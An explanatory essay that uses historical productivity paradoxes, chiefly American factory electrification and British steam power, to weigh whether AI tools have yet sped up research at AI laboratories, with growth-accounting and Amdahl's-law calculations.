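# Productivity paradoxes as precedents for the delayed effect of AI tools on AI research

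## What a productivity paradox is, and what it would mean for AI research

A productivity paradox occurs when a technology is widely used but measured productivity, for a whole economy or industry, does not grow faster. Economists took up the term as computers spread in the 1980s. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a New York Times Book Review piece on Stephen Cohen and John Zysman's *Manufacturing Matters*, the economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Cohen and Zysman argued that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing. They said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, since any break would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt a revolution had happened, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan.

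The economic historian Paul David (2000) recalls in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that the remark soon became the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, so people who expect delayed benefits from a new tool can cite this as a precedent.

The companies that build the most capable AI systems present a similar puzzle. They use their own models to write software and run experiments. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase in May 2026. The company also claims that AI tools already make it move much faster.

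Two measures help show whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of general capability. The time horizon, from the testing organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Progress has sped up on the time horizon, which Anthropic estimates is doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven.

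People disagree about why the trend steepened. Laboratories also bought far more computing power in those years and changed how they train models, so the steeper trend alone does not show that AI tools caused it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, presents the method as a way to detect rapid accelerations, including any that might come from automating AI research, but the index does not separate the effect of AI tools from that of new chips.

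In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that AI's own contribution is enough to speed it up without growth in human labour or computing power. On their rough calibration, this would require each one-unit gain in model capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on their own), and they think it has been rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them had called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical. It forecasts that models will become central to building their successors, but that progress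 will stay closer to linear than exponential because adding computing power and AI agents also adds waste and repetition.

AI tools could permanently double a laboratory's speed without causing self-sustaining acceleration, so a figure below the 15% threshold leaves open whether the tools have helped. The laboratories also do not exactly fit the definition of a paradox. Overall productivity growth had slowed in Solow's day, whereas overall progress in AI has sped up by some measures, and it is unclear how much of that increase the tools account for.

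### What productivity figures count

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 200 loaves with 20 hours of work has a labour productivity of 10 loaves an hour. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises only when the bakery gets more out of the same people and ovens, for instance by moving the ovens closer to the mixing benches. Buying a second oven raises loaves per hour but may leave total factor productivity unchanged.

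Growth accounting is the arithmetic that divides growth in labour productivity among its sources. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, gives the usual split:

growth in output per hour = contribution of labour quality + contribution of capital deepening + growth in total factor productivity

Labour quality covers skills and experience, and capital deepening means more or better equipment for each worker. Suppose output per hour grows by 2% in a year, and economists attribute 1 percentage point of that to capital deepening and 0.3 points to labour quality. Total factor productivity growth is the remaining 0.7 points. Economists calculate it by subtraction because they can't observe it directly, so it includes technical progress and any errors in the other terms.

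The split matters for a new technology because firms invest in it before it makes them more efficient. When firms buy computers or build data centres, the equipment alone can raise output per hour, but Sytsma notes that growth in total factor productivity typically takes longer to emerge.

Economists usually expect general-purpose technologies to take the longest to raise productivity. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the Journal of Econometrics in 1995) established the term in economics. A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Factories and homes both adopted it, motors kept improving, and putting a motor on each machine let factories adopt new layouts such as the assembly line. A machine that only slices bread would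 not qualify. Much of the eventual gain comes from the further inventions, so it has to wait until people make them.

Neither Epoch's index nor the time horizon is a productivity figure in the economists' sense, because both track the level of capability that AI systems have reached without dividing it by the staff and chips used. Algorithmic efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues call it, comes closer to total factor productivity. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. In one simple version, better algorithms cut the training time for matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. To judge whether AI tools speed up research, one would want to compare the growth of this efficiency with the researchers and computing power used to improve it. Only the laboratories can report how fast their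 algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and Cunningham and colleagues count both among the biggest unknowns.

### Why a gain may not show

David sorts economists' responses to the computer puzzle into three groups. Some say the statistics miss the gain, some say enthusiasts oversold the technology, and others say the gain is real but still to come, with a transition that is slower, harder and more expensive than people first supposed.

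Mismeasurement could make productivity growth look slower than it is because statisticians calculate real output by adjusting the money value of sales with a price index. If the index overstates price rises, it understates growth in real output and productivity. New products make this worse, since agencies tend to add them to the index after the steepest part of their price fall. David points out that mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the error has grown, because a constant error lowers measured growth equally in every period. Many versions of the argument fail this condition. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), which restates Solow's puzzle for the AI of the 2010s, applies similar reasoning to the slowdown that began around 2005. It cites several studies, with different methods and data, in which mismeasurement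 is not the main cause.

In AI laboratories, measurements can err in either direction. Lines of code are easy to count but overstate the tools' benefit. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and concedes that this almost certainly exaggerates the true gain. Capability tests can understate a model's ability when they run out of hard tasks. METR could establish only that one of Anthropic's 2026 models had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because that was near the top of what its tasks could measure.

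As examples of overselling, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list disappointments such as nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter, and Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction that artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. They accept that AI could join the list, but when they wrote, they thought it was too early to dismiss the optimism. David's version of the overselling explanation also includes the possibility that people may have exaggerated the share of firms' spending that went to computers.

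David himself thinks that a new general-purpose technology needs new plant, skills, forms of organisation, law and habits, which typically take decades to put in place. Productivity may even suffer meanwhile, since old equipment loses its value and firms put resources into experiments that lead nowhere. He expects a recovery but writes that no automatic market mechanism guarantees one.

Economists had tended to treat these accounts as competitors, which David thinks was misleading because all of them can be true at once. A slow transition even contributes to the other two. It adds to mismeasurement by bringing new goods to market faster than a statistical system built for mass production can track them. It also leads to disappointment. David describes "technological presbyopia", named after the long-sightedness that comes with age, in which enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but the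 obstacles just ahead poorly. When the early promises fail, other observers dismiss the technology as hype. Because the accounts are compatible, refuting one does little to establish another. Showing that the statistics are sound, for example, leaves both overselling and delay as possible explanations.

A fourth possibility is that the gain is real but covers only a small part of the work. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, considers a version of this for computers, which made up a relatively small share of both GDP and the capital stock and so, in an economic sense, were not everywhere. David reports a similar calculation by the economist Daniel Sichel, in which computer hardware and software grew by roughly 17% and 15% a year between 1987 and 1993 but added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual output growth because they earned such a small share of income. David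 accepts that this may be right but objects that it doesn't explain the collapse in total factor productivity growth. The objection has less force for AI research, where there is no such collapse to explain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a related idea, that a few firms capture the gains and waste much of them fighting over who gets them, as with AI for pricing online advertisements or trading securities. That idea is about who benefits, whereas the narrow-gain account is about how much of the work gets faster and can be written as a formula.

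### A delay and a limit

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher spends 12 of 40 weekly hours writing code, so that p is 30%. If a tool makes the coding ten times faster, those 12 hours shrink to 1.2 and the other 28 stay the same. The week's work then takes 29.2 hours, which is about 1.37 times faster. Even if the tool wrote the code instantly, the work would still take 28 hours, so the speed-up could not exceed about 1.43 times.

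| Share of the work that speeds up (p) | That share becomes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

A laboratory soon stops gaining from better tools for the same tasks (moving along a row of the table), but it keeps gaining as it extends the tools to more of its work (moving down a column).

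The p in the formula is the share of working time that the task took up before the tool arrived. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't make p 80%, because it is a share of the code and not of working time. If writing code took up 30% of the researchers' time, even a tool that wrote all of it instantly would make them only 1.43 times as fast. Measuring p after the tool arrives also gives the wrong value. The imaginary researcher now spends 1.2 hours out of 29.2 on code, about 4%, and anyone who used that figure as p would conclude that the tool hardly mattered.

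The formula also assumes that people go on doing the same mix of work. In economists' terms, it sets the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another, at zero. In practice, when code takes less time to write, researchers write more of it. Anthropic describes staff using Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that nobody would otherwise have got to. The formula leaves out this extra output, which is probably worth less per hour than the work people already thought worth doing. A tool can also reduce the speed-up by adding to the slow part of the work. If checking the machine's code takes the imaginary researcher four more hours a week, the speed-up drops from 1.37 to 1.20.

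The limit that Amdahl's law describes is permanent unless p grows. A delay ends once firms have rebuilt their factories or retrained their staff, and the work as a whole then speeds up with no further improvement in the tool. Until then, a delay looks just like a limit, because in both cases a single task gets much faster and the whole barely speeds up.

Code review shows how hard it is to tell a delay from a ceiling from the inside. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck as AI tools increase the amount of code the company produces. This may be only a delay. The company already has an automated reviewer read proposed changes, and in a retrospective test that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If such reviewers improve enough for people to stop reading most changes, review joins the part of the work that speeds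 up, and p grows. If people have to keep reading the code, for safety or because only they can judge it, the ceiling stays. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible lasting bottlenecks, including human judgement about what is worth trying and the computing power for experiments.

Anyone who attributes a missing gain to delay therefore needs to explain what people still have to build or learn, and roughly how long that should take. Without that explanation, delay can be used to explain away any result, which is close to Solow's objection to Cohen and Zysman. Growth in p over time is better evidence than the total, and so is any sign that the teams that reorganised first have pulled ahead.

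The total is also a poor guide in AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models improvements as compounding when the feedback from AI to AI research outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. In that model, compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without compounding.

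## Factory electrification, 1881 to 1929

American manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Paul David made this gap the standard precedent for delayed gains from a new technology. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos, the machines that generate electric current, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared this delay to Solow's computer puzzle. He argued that electricity raised productivity only after it had spread for decades and factories had changed to suit it, though he cautioned against reading the parallel too literally.

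### From one engine to a motor on each machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs the engineering history from what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time. In a steam-driven factory, one large engine usually powered everything. Belts carried its power to line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. More belts passed through holes in the ceiling to reach the floors above. The line shafts turned shorter rods called countershafts, and each machine was connected to a countershaft by its own belt. To start a machine, the operator pulled a lever that moved this belt from a free-spinning pulley to one that turned the machine.

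The system of shafts that carried power from the engine to the machines determined the shape of the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Owners built factories with several floors to keep every machine fairly close to the engine, and the buildings had to be strong enough to hold up the shafting. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. Devine cites estimates that the shafting alone used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the entire factory stopped.

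The first electric factories replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors in the basement turned the old shafts, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed as it was.

In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A shop could work overtime without turning the shafts in the others, and it could face in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive with belts from a single engine. Inside each shop, however, the machines still had to line up with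 a shaft.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Devine puts the whole cost of driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, at probably about a twentieth of production cost. By Amdahl's law, even free power would have raised productivity by only about 5%. *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth 1993) likewise concludes that electricity could hardly beat steam on energy costs where steam was already established, so it had to offer something that steam could not easily do.

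Electricity's advantage came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so parts went straight from one operation to the next. They could put the whole process on one floor because wires could carry power to distant machines, and roofs could be lighter and cheaper because they no longer had to hold up shafts. The clear space overhead also let cranes move materials anywhere in the plant. This mattered because, according to one speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895, getting work into and out of a machine often took longer than the cutting itself.

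Unit drive also meant that a breakdown affected one machine instead of a whole shop. It kept machines at a steadier speed, since belts tended to slip, and it made expansion easier because a firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. In a case study of the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut, the historian E. B. Kapstein argues that easier expansion was the main reason for the switch.

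These gains extended far beyond power, which made up only 5% of costs. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on the effects of electric driving. Many said they had raised output by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports probably overstate the typical gain, because they came from early adopters, who had the most to gain, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to speak up at a technical meeting. But even a gain half as large would have exceeded the 5% that free power would have saved.

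### When the gain appeared

Electric motors supplied about 0.3% of the horsepower that drove American factory machinery in 1889 and just under 5% in 1899. By Devine's figures, the share then rose to just under 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. According to the economist John Kendrick's series, which Devine reprints, output rose 64% over that last decade, while hours worked fell 5% and capital input rose only 8%.

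The surge was also unusually broad. David and Wright find that productivity growth in the 1920s fit what the economist Arnold Harberger called the yeast pattern, in which growth rises across industries together, rather than the mushroom pattern, in which it appears in unpredictable places. Of 14 major industry groups, 13 had faster productivity growth in 1919–1929 than in the previous decade. The one that slowed, transport equipment, did so only because its earlier growth had been exceptional. Such breadth suggests causes that affected nearly every factory. Electricity is an obvious candidate, but other things also changed throughout American manufacturing in those years.

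### Why growth peaks late

Part of the delay follows from arithmetic. Suppose that a factory with electric drive needs a share s less labour and capital for each unit of output, and that such factories make a share D of all output. If the old method needs 1 unit of input, the average factory needs 1 − sD, so

productivity = 1 / (1 − sD)

Productivity grows only while D is growing. New techniques often spread along an S-shaped curve called a logistic, slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again when few users remain to convert. On such a curve, D rises each year by rD(1 − D), where r sets the speed. Dividing the yearly change in productivity by its level then gives

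productivity growth = s r D(1 − D) / (1 − sD)

The top of this fraction is largest when D is one half. The bottom shrinks as D rises, because each further saving comes out of a smaller total cost, and this pushes the peak slightly later. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 2D + sD² = 0, so growth peaks at

D = (1 − √(1 − s)) / s

With s at 30%, productivity growth peaks when D is about 54%. An r of 0.15 takes D from 5% to about half in twenty years, which is close to what happened between 1899 and 1919. Productivity then grows by about 0.2% a year when D is 5%, 0.9% when it is 25%, and 1.3% when it is 50%. An economist studying the national figures when D was 5% would find almost no effect, even though every adopter had already cut its inputs by 30%. The formula produces this delay without assuming any learning period inside the firm. The faster growth is also temporary, because productivity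 levels off once everyone has switched, although it stays at the higher level.

The formula can be checked against the record by putting Devine's shares into it directly, with no assumption about the shape of the curve.

| Period | Electric share of factory horsepower | Yearly growth from the formula, s = 30% | Yearly growth as measured (David and Wright) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1909 | 0.3% to 25% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
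| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The formula roughly matches the slow start, but it puts as much of the gain in the 1910s as in the 1920s, and its total effect is far too small.

The timing is easier to explain. The electric share counts every motor, including those that turned old shafts in old buildings, but the large savings came from unit drive. Nobody collected full data on which system factories used, but Devine offers an indirect measure. Unit drive often needs five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor must handle its own machine's peak load. Power capacity per unit of capital barely changed between 1889 and 1909, dipped by 1919, and then rose by 36% over the next decade. This fits Devine's other evidence that unit drive became common only after the First World War. David and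 Wright suggest that the war may also have held back investment, leaving factories with catching up to do in the 1920s. Measured growth averaged about 2.7% a year from 1909 to 1929, still well above the formula's 1%.

The size of the surge is harder to explain. Even if every American factory had gone from no electric drive to full unit drive within the decade, a 30% saving in inputs would have raised productivity by only 43%, compared with the actual rise of 76% in Kendrick's figures. The 30% assumption is also generous. Crocker's summary gives an output gain of 20 to 30% from the same inputs, which is equivalent to a saving of only 17 to 23%. Either unit drive saved much more than early adopters reported, or other changes produced a large part of the surge.

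A third possibility is that the underlying surge was smaller than it looks. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) uses a Kalman filter, a statistical method, to separate the slowly changing trend in productivity from the business cycle. Labour productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, but Ristuccia and Solomou attribute part of this to the cycle. They estimate that the trend growth rate rose between about 1906 and 1924 and then held steady. Comparing complete cycles, they put the lasting increase in annual growth at about one percentage point.

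David and Wright reject the idea that the break came from the business cycle. Their trend lines show labour productivity growing 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 and 5.1% a year in 1919–1929. But a line fitted only to the 1920s cannot be used to distinguish a lasting change from one long upswing, so Ristuccia and Solomou's longer series is better evidence about the trend. Their estimate of one percentage point is also much closer to what the diffusion formula can explain. The match is only rough because the two measures differ: output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. If Ristuccia and Solomou are right, electricity could account for most of the lasting change but not for the exceptional growth of the 1920s.

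### What held factories back

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption mainly to old factories that were still worth running. Suppose an old factory makes a part for 100 cents in wages, fuel and materials, and a new electric one makes it for 80. If building the new factory adds 30 cents to each part, the owner does better to keep the old one until it wears out, because the money already spent on it is gone either way. An owner who needs a new factory anyway will choose the electric design.

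Devine's evidence fits this reasoning. Electricity companies found it easier to sell complete drive systems to firms constructing new buildings than to firms that already generated their own power. Owners of older plants tended to add motors to their existing equipment, which increased their capital without changing how the work flowed. High investment in the 1920s then let many firms build new plants.

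Power was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when the rates of the regional electricity companies fell sharply in real terms. Rates could fall because steam turbines produced power more cheaply than steam engines, alternating current made it economical to send power over long distances, and a shift from city to state regulation helped large regional networks raise money. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919, and generated the rest themselves.

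Electricity cost at most about 3% of production, so its price was probably a smaller obstacle than the need for a power station. Without a cheap supplier, a factory that wanted motors throughout the plant had to build its own generators, with enough capacity for the busiest hour. Many small firms could not afford this, and larger firms that had built generators did not want to write them off early. Ristuccia and Solomou add that an electricity company could meet the same demand with less equipment, because its customers did not all need their peak power at once.

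The machines also took time to change. In 1901 manufacturers still designed most machine tools, such as lathes, to run from a shaft and belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models for individual motors, and one engineer was calling for a complete redesign of machine tools around electric motors. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

The type of motor also caused delay. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary, which ruled them out for many uses. This mattered less as factories adopted specialised machines that ran within a narrow range of speeds, although Devine could not tell whether the motors encouraged this specialisation or only benefited from it.

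Manufacturers also had to learn what electricity was good for. In Devine's account, most of them before the 1890s thought of it as a way to bring power to the factory. In the 1890s they began to see it as a way to distribute power inside the factory, and only later as a way to increase production. A firm could not count on a gain from just buying motors, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work for free.

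In this explanation, the delay came from things people had to build and learn, and most of these obstacles can be dated from their own records. Someone in 1900 could have predicted a delay from the old buildings, scarce power and unsuitable machine tools. Predicting its length would have been much harder, because the fall in power prices depended on regulation and finance as much as on engineering.

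### The other changes of the 1920s

Labour became much more expensive in the same period. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year. The war interrupted this immigration, and new laws in the early 1920s ended it. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade before. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, and that this reinforced the effect of electrification. An electrified factory with a continuous flow of work was easy to disrupt, so it needed reliable staff. A worker with an independently powered machine also had more room to specialise and use judgement.

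The wage rise was a second cause of the productivity surge, which makes it harder to say how much electricity contributed, but it does not explain why electrification took so long. If firms had merely replaced expensive workers with machines, industries with faster growth in output per hour should have had slower growth in output per unit of capital. David and Wright find that the two tended to rise together in the 1920s. This counts against simple replacement, and is what we would expect if better layouts helped both, though reorganised hiring and training could have had a similar effect.

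Mass production spread in the same decade. Ford's Highland Park plant had perfected its assembly layout shortly before the First World War, and other firms copied it quickly because Ford openly promoted the method. Wires suited such a plant better than shafts did, but the idea of moving work past a fixed sequence of stations did not come from electricity. Automated materials handling and continuous chemical processing also spread in this period. David and Wright treat these as part of electrification, which is reasonable but credits electricity with gains that came partly from other inventions.

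The most direct evidence that electricity raised productivity comes from differences between industries. In the 1920s capital per unit of output fell in 15 of the 17 major industry groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Industries that had electrified more of their power tended to gain more output per unit of capital, and this link grew stronger over the decade. A weakness of this comparison is that fast-growing industries build more new factories, which would be electric but also more productive for other reasons, such as better machines and fuller use of capacity. Comparing plants of the same age within an industry would separate these effects, but David and Wright compare whole industries.

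### Britain and other countries

Britain provides a partial test, because its wages rose about as fast as America's but its electricity supply developed much later. David and Wright estimate that real wages in manufacturing rose by about 4.5% a year in Britain and 4.4% in the United States from 1913 to 1924. Britain had many small local electricity companies and few large regional networks. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933.

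Productivity responded later and more weakly in Britain. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year between 1873 and 1913 and by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Growth was faster after 1929 than before, as one would expect if factories had been waiting for the grid. Capital per unit of output fell in every British manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937. The American pattern was similar, although the two economies had little else in common in the 1920s, when Britain was suffering from lost export markets and an overvalued currency.

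The comparison also shows that higher wages alone did not produce the American surge. Wages rose in both countries, but the increase in productivity growth was more than three times as large in the United States. David and Wright (1999) point to schooling as one reason in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, an earlier version of their essay. American industry could hire high-school graduates who could read instructions, do basic arithmetic and adapt to a series of new routines. In Britain, the old apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. David and Wright also note that American firms had long experience of managing with high wages. These explanations are plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot show which of their many differences mattered.

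The extent of British electrification depends on the measure. David and Wright look at the spread of electric power through industry and conclude that Britain had essentially caught up with the United States by the end of the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou instead measure electricity use per worker. They find that an American factory worker used about three times as much as a British or German one for most of the period between the wars, and that Britain in 1938 was roughly where the United States had been in the early 1920s. Both findings can be true, because a factory can run entirely on electricity and still use little of it. Electricity use per worker may better reflect how much powered machinery each worker had, which is closer to what raises output per hour.

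Ristuccia and Solomou's figures for Britain support a delay of roughly the expected length. British and German factories in 1925 used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1912. British labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year between 1870 and 1913, 1.5% between 1913 and 1929, and 2.5% between 1929 and 1937, so most of the increase came a decade or more after the American increase. American output per worker went from about twice Britain's to about 2.5 times by 1922, then returned to about twice in the 1930s. The severity of the American depression may explain part of that return.

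Germany fits the pattern less well. Its labour productivity grew quickly between 1925 and 1938, at 2.8% a year, but this growth could not be distinguished from earlier German booms unrelated to widespread factory electrification, and output per worker never returned to its pre-war trend. Ristuccia and Solomou attribute this to the special circumstances of the period, including the lost war, hyperinflation, depression and tight state control of the economy. They conclude that electrification was possibly necessary for a lasting acceleration but certainly not sufficient.

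Estimates disagree about when productivity growth accelerated in Japan. David and Wright rely on figures by Ryoshin Minami, in which total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 2.2% a year in 1908–1920, 4.3% in the 1920s and 2.2% in the 1930s, which looks like a milder version of the American surge. They acknowledge that another set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years on either side. Ristuccia and Solomou's labour productivity series also puts the acceleration later, with growth of 0.4% a year between 1916 and 1927 and 3.1% a year between 1927 and 1938.

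Japan is a clearer example of the gain taking a different form. Many small Japanese workshops had never used steam, which was too expensive at their scale. Small electric motors let weaving shops switch from hand looms to power looms and helped small match factories survive against a Swedish-controlled competitor. These shops also had no steam-era layout to replace, and by 1930 Japan had completed the change to electric power more fully than the United States. Wengenroth mentions a general hope among early enthusiasts that electricity would revive the small workshop.

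The strongest challenge to electricity as a general explanation for productivity growth is Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014). It added France to their earlier comparison and found no general productivity boost from electric power, with gains varying widely between economies. This was a considerable change from their 2002 view that electrification could persuasively explain the growth in manufacturing productivity across the industrial world in the 1920s and 1930s.

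The finding is most damaging to economic models in which a general-purpose technology brings a productivity bonus wherever it spreads. David and Wright claimed less. In their account, the size of the gain depends on cheap power, new factories, wages and schooling, so they would expect results to vary widely. But this also makes their account harder to refute, because a missing gain in any one country can be attributed to whichever condition was absent there. Solow saw much the same weakness in Cohen and Zysman's argument.

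## Steam power and mechanised cotton spinning

Electricity gave American productivity its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Two earlier technologies help show whether that delay was typical. Steam power in Britain took about twice as long, mainly because early engines burned too much coal to be worth buying in most industries. Mechanised cotton spinning in France had effective machines from the beginning, but mill owners still needed about a generation to work out how to organise factories around them.

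### Steam's contribution to British growth

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker. He counted two effects: firms installed more steam power for each worker, and that power became cheaper. For the engines that drove mines and mills, the calculation was

steam's contribution = steam's share of national income × growth in steam horsepower per worker + yearly saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP

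Between 1870 and 1910, income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying these gives a contribution of about 0.09 percentage points to annual growth. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower, including coal, labour and the engine itself, fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which adds about 0.05 points a year over the 40 years. Together, the two effects contributed 0.14 points a year.

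Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships and added them in. The table gives his results in percentage points a year.

| Period | Mine and mill engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

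James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts puts the lag before steam's main effect at about 80 years in one passage and about 100 in another. The two figures correspond to the start and end of the peak period.

The length of the delay depends on which use of steam is measured. Railways accounted for almost two thirds of steam's peak contribution to productivity growth, and they spread quickly. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 Britain's railway capital was worth 30% of GDP. Engines in mines and mills made their largest contribution after 1870, more than a century after Watt patented his engine.

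The economist Robert Fogel objected to this method, arguing that only the efficiency gain should count because money spent on engines would otherwise have earned a normal return elsewhere. The efficiency parts of Crafts's estimates add up to less than 0.01 points a year before 1830, 0.04 in 1830–1850, 0.21 in 1850–1870 and 0.16 after that. Steam's contribution is then about half as large, but it still peaks in 1850–1870.

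Crafts also left out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other work. He thinks they were negligible before 1850 because inventors originally developed the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Spillovers were probably larger after that, when better engines gave factories a steadier flow of power, so including them would strengthen his conclusion about timing.

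Even at its peak, steam contributed only roughly a third of growth in output per worker. It added 0.41 percentage points a year, while the national accounts Crafts uses imply total growth of about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873. By the same method, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when Solow could not see the effect of computers in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests that the true paradox may be that people expected so much of computers.

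### Why early engines were hard to justify

The engines that mines used before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and those of the early twentieth century 2. A mill that needed 100 horsepower for a 12-hour day would have burned 15,000 pounds of coal a day with Watt's engine and 6,000 with a mid-century one.

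In a Lancashire textile mill, the annual cost of one steam horsepower was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.4 in 1850 and £8.0 in 1870. Meanwhile, water power remained good enough for many uses. Steam caught up with water in Britain only in 1830, when each supplied about 165,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. By 1870 steam supplied nine times as much power as water, but almost half of it went to mining and cotton textiles, and farming had barely adopted steam.

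The key improvement was high pressure, which Cornish engineers were already using in tin mines early in the century because coal was very expensive there. Lancashire mill owners did not follow them because their coal was cheap, they needed reliable power, and the new engines cost more to install. High pressure made economic sense in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s, and engineers put much more effort into it after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved coal.

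Fuel use can limit a technology, as it did with steamships, which had to carry their own coal, every ton of which displaced cargo. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but the engines of that period used about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, which made most voyages unprofitable. In 1870, voyages longer than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable. By the 1890s, steamers could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East.

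Owners of existing mills also had reason to wait, as they did with electricity. American steam engines improved around 1850 and offered year-round power and a cheaper way to expand, but *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) finds that few water-powered mills switched. New mills accounted for most of the adoption of steam. However, many small new mills still opened with water power and then faced the same barrier to switching as older ones. An earlier version of the paper, which used census returns from lumber and flour mills between 1850 and 1880, attributes the barrier mainly to money that owners had already sunk into their water-powered equipment. So replacing old firms with new ones does not necessarily end a delay.

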